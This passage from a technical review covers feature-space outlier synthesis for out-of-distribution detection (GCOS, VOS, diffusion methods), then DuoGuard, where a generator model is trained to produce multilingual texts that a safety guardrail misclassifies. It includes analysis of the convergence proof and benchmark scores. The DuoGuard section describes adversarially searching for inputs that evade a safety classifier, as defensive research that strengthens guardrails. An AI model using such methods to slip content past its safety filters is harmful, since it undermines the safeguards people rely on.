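Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, revisited VOS and outlier synthesis in feature space. They argued that real anomalies are often not Gaussian, so samples from a Gaussian may represent them poorly. If the feature space does not separate normal and abnormal inputs well, the samples may also overlap with normal data or fall in irrelevant regions. Their method, GCOS, uses the directions in which the features of a class hardly vary.

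GCOS finds these directions with principal component analysis, which describes the spread of a class by perpendicular directions $v_i$ and the variance $\lambda_i$ along each. It sets aside the largest components, which together account for at least 90% of the variance, and chooses a direction v from the rest. An outlier is then the class mean μ plus a multiple of v:

$$z_{ood} = \mu + \alpha v$$

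The multiple α should be neither so small that the outlier looks like real data nor so large that it is trivial to recognise. To set it, GCOS computes a squared Mahalanobis distance for each example in a separate calibration set, with a tiny constant to prevent division by zero:

$$S(z) = \sum_{i} \frac{\big((z - \mu)^\top v_i\big)^2}{\lambda_i + \epsilon}$$

It then finds the values of α at which the outlier's score equals the 95th and 99th percentiles of the calibration scores and draws α at random between them.

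For example, suppose the variance along v is 0.01 and the two percentiles are 100 and 121. Ignoring the tiny constant, the score is α²/0.01, so α lies between 1.0 and 1.1. The standard deviation along v is 0.1, so the outlier is 10 to 11 standard deviations from the mean in a single direction. A virtual outlier from VOS instead deviates only slightly more than real features do in each of many directions. Both kinds can have total scores near the edge of the data, but the pattern of deviations is more unusual in outliers from GCOS.

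GCOS resembles the Waterloo group's 2019 autoencoder method, which added steps perpendicular to the data in pixel space. Like that method, GCOS does not completely separate its outliers from the data, because 1% to 5% of the calibration examples have higher scores than any given outlier.

The percentiles come from conformal prediction, a statistical method for making predictions with a guaranteed error rate. If a new example comes from the same distribution as the calibration set, its score exceeds the 95th percentile about 5% of the time. The guarantee requires the calibration examples and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. GCOS violates this condition during training because the calibration set influences the outliers, which then change the network. Karzanov and Detyniecki therefore claim no guarantee for the synthesis and keep a second calibration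 set for optional statistical tests afterwards.

The training loss compares the strangeness s of a real feature with that of an outlier:

$$\max\big(0,\; s(z_{in}) - s(z_{ood}) + m\big)$$

The margin loss is zero once the outlier's score is higher by at least the margin m, so outliers that the network already separates well have no further effect. The margin adapts to the spread of scores in each batch. The main version measures strangeness by energy and uses the Mahalanobis distance only to place the outliers.

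Karzanov and Detyniecki focus on near-OOD inputs, such as an unfamiliar breed for a classifier of animal breeds, where outlier exposure had helped least in 2018. They report better results than earlier methods with the standard energy score.

### How much of the feedback loop remains

Joint training has a feedback loop between the classifier and the generated samples. The later methods differ in whether they keep it:

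| Method | Boundary it aims for | Pretrained models used for synthesis | Does training the final classifier or detector change later outliers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOS | Edge of each class's Gaussian in feature space | None | Yes |
| Dream-OOD | Low-density parts of a text-aligned feature space | CLIP, Stable Diffusion | No |
| BOOD | Class boundary in a text-aligned feature space | CLIP, Stable Diffusion | No |
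| SynOOD | Energy threshold of a fixed classifier | LLaVA, Stable Diffusion, ResNet-50 | No |
| GCOS | Low-variance directions, between two percentiles | None | Yes |

The diffusion methods generate all their outliers before training the final classifier or detector, as the open-set methods of 2017 and 2018 did. The outliers therefore cannot adapt to what the classifier has learned.

VOS and GCOS have no generator with its own loss, but they recompute their outliers from features that change as the classifier trains. If the network halves the distance of every feature from its class mean, the estimated standard deviations also halve, and new virtual outliers from VOS move closer to the mean by the same proportion. Making the classes more compact therefore never separates them from the outliers, so the network has to change how energy varies with distance instead. Du and colleagues do not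 prove that this process converges.

The VOS experiments showed that the training loop needs a good starting point. On Pascal VOC, the uncertainty loss was added only after 12,000 of 18,000 training steps, when the classes were already well separated. In a tuning experiment with noisy copies of the photographs as OOD inputs, this gave an AUROC of 83.4%, compared with 78.6% when the loss was added after 2,000 steps. Lee and colleagues' demonstrations also relied on a pretrained classifier. VOS can at least get its starting point from ordinary training on the known classes, without nearby outliers.

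### DuoGuard: a game for text

Researchers have also trained a generator against a classifier on text, for a different purpose. In *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025) train a guardrail, a small classifier that decides whether a message to or from a chatbot is safe. Most labelled examples are in English, so they use a language model to generate more in French, German and Spanish.

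The generated texts are not outliers to reject. Each comes from a labelled "seed" text x and should keep its label y, safe or unsafe. The generator looks for texts $\tilde x$ that the classifier labels wrongly, as ConfGAN's generator looked for images on which the classifier was wrongly confident:

$$\min_{p_\theta} \max_{p_\phi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tilde x \sim p_\phi}\big[-\log p_\theta(y \mid \tilde x)\big] - \beta\, KL(p_\phi \,\|\, p_{ref})$$

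Here $p_\theta$ is the classifier and $p_\phi$ is the generator. The KL term keeps the generator close to a reference language model, $p_{ref}$, which is the discriminator's role in joint training. Because $p_{ref}$ is fixed, it cannot start a cycle.

For a fixed classifier, the best generator has an exact formula:

$$p_\phi(\tilde x \mid x, y) \propto p_{ref}(\tilde x \mid x, y) \; p_\theta(y \mid \tilde x)^{-1/\beta}$$

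Suppose the reference model produces one of two texts with equal probability, and the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on one and 0.1 on the other. At β = 1, the best generator produces the harder text 90% of the time. At β = 10, it does so only 55% of the time, because the KL term keeps it closer to the reference model.

### What the convergence proof assumes

Deng and colleagues prove that the game has an equilibrium and that alternating best responses converge to it if β is large enough. The proof shows that a full round of updates brings any two starting points closer together. It bounds the factor by which their distance shrinks and requires

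$$\frac{4}{\alpha\, \beta\, \delta\, \gamma^{1 + 1/\beta}} < 1$$

The set of possible texts must be finite. The constant α is a lower limit on the generator's probability of producing each text, averaged over the seeds. The constant γ is a lower limit on the probability the classifier gives each label, and δ is a lower limit on the sum that normalises the generator's formula.

These conditions require a very large β. With N possible texts, α cannot exceed 1/N, since the probabilities sum to 1. With two labels, γ cannot exceed 1/2. Substituting these limits and the largest δ the conditions allow shows that β must exceed 8N. With only a million possible texts, β would have to exceed 8 million, and the best generator would change the probability of any text by less than one part in a million relative to the reference model.

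The proof therefore guarantees convergence only when the generator hardly responds to the classifier. Training may well converge at much smaller values of β, but the proof does not cover them. It also updates whole probability distributions, as Goodfellow and colleagues' original GAN proof did, and the actual procedure differs in several other ways:

| | Convergence proof | Actual training |
|---|---|---|
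| Classifier | Best response to the current generator | Retrains from scratch on the seeds and all misclassified texts collected so far |
| Generator | Best response to the current classifier | Learns from pairs of texts, preferring one that the classifier got wrong |
| Generated texts | Unfiltered | Filtered for label, length and refusals |
| Labels | Safe or unsafe | Twelve categories of harm, or none |

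The generator's update uses direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the preferred text in each pair relative to the other. In theory, this method has the same optimum as the generator's objective in the game, but a training round on a limited number of pairs may not reach it.

Some of these changes probably make training more stable. The classifier keeps the texts it misclassified earlier, so it is less likely to repeat those mistakes once the generator produces different texts. If a text from an unsafe seed is harmless and the classifier correctly classifies it as safe, the procedure counts this as a mistake and rewards the generator. To reduce such errors, Deng and colleagues ask the original language model to rate each text's harmfulness from 1 to 5, and they discard texts whose rating does not fit the seed's label. This filter is the text counterpart of removing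 outliers that contain familiar objects, and it depends on how reliable the model's ratings are.

### What DuoGuard achieved

The generator has 8 billion parameters and proposes eight texts per seed. The classifier, DuoGuard, has 0.5 billion. Deng and colleagues compared it with other guardrails on six benchmarks. The English F1 scores were as follows:

| Benchmark | DuoGuard, 0.5 billion | LlamaGuard3, 1 billion | LlamaGuard3, 8 billion |
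|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 82.3 | 43.4 | 88.4 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.8 | 36.8 | 79.0 |
| ToxicChat | 70.1 | 22.3 | 54.0 |
| BeaverTails | 86.1 | 51.6 | 70.1 |
| RTP-LX | 91.7 | 54.6 | 48.5 |
| XSafety | 48.5 | 62.3 | 40.5 |
| Average | 74.9 | 45.2 | 63.4 |

DuoGuard has a clear lead on average and needs about 16 milliseconds per text, compared with 59 for the larger LlamaGuard3. Its seed data include the training sets of ToxicChat and BeaverTails, which gives it an advantage on those two benchmarks. When they are excluded, its average lead over the larger LlamaGuard3 shrinks from 11.5 points to 9.2. When RTP-LX is excluded as well, the larger LlamaGuard3 is ahead by 2.1 points.

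DuoGuard's averages in the other languages were slightly lower, at 71.9 for French and 72.7 for Spanish. The paper gives the German average as 71.9 in one table and 73.9 in another.

The generated texts also helped classifiers other than the one the generator was trained to fool. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on them averaged 76.2 in English, and a version based on Llama-3.2, the model behind the smaller LlamaGuard3, reached 75.7.

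The results are weaker evidence for the value of the game itself. Scores in French, German and Spanish rose substantially after the first round, but so did the amount of training data in those languages. English made up 81% of the seed data and only 13% of the new texts. The ablations in the main text vary the seed languages and the number of rounds, but do not compare the trained generator with an untrained one that produces the same amount of text. Simple translation or paraphrase might account for much of the improvement.
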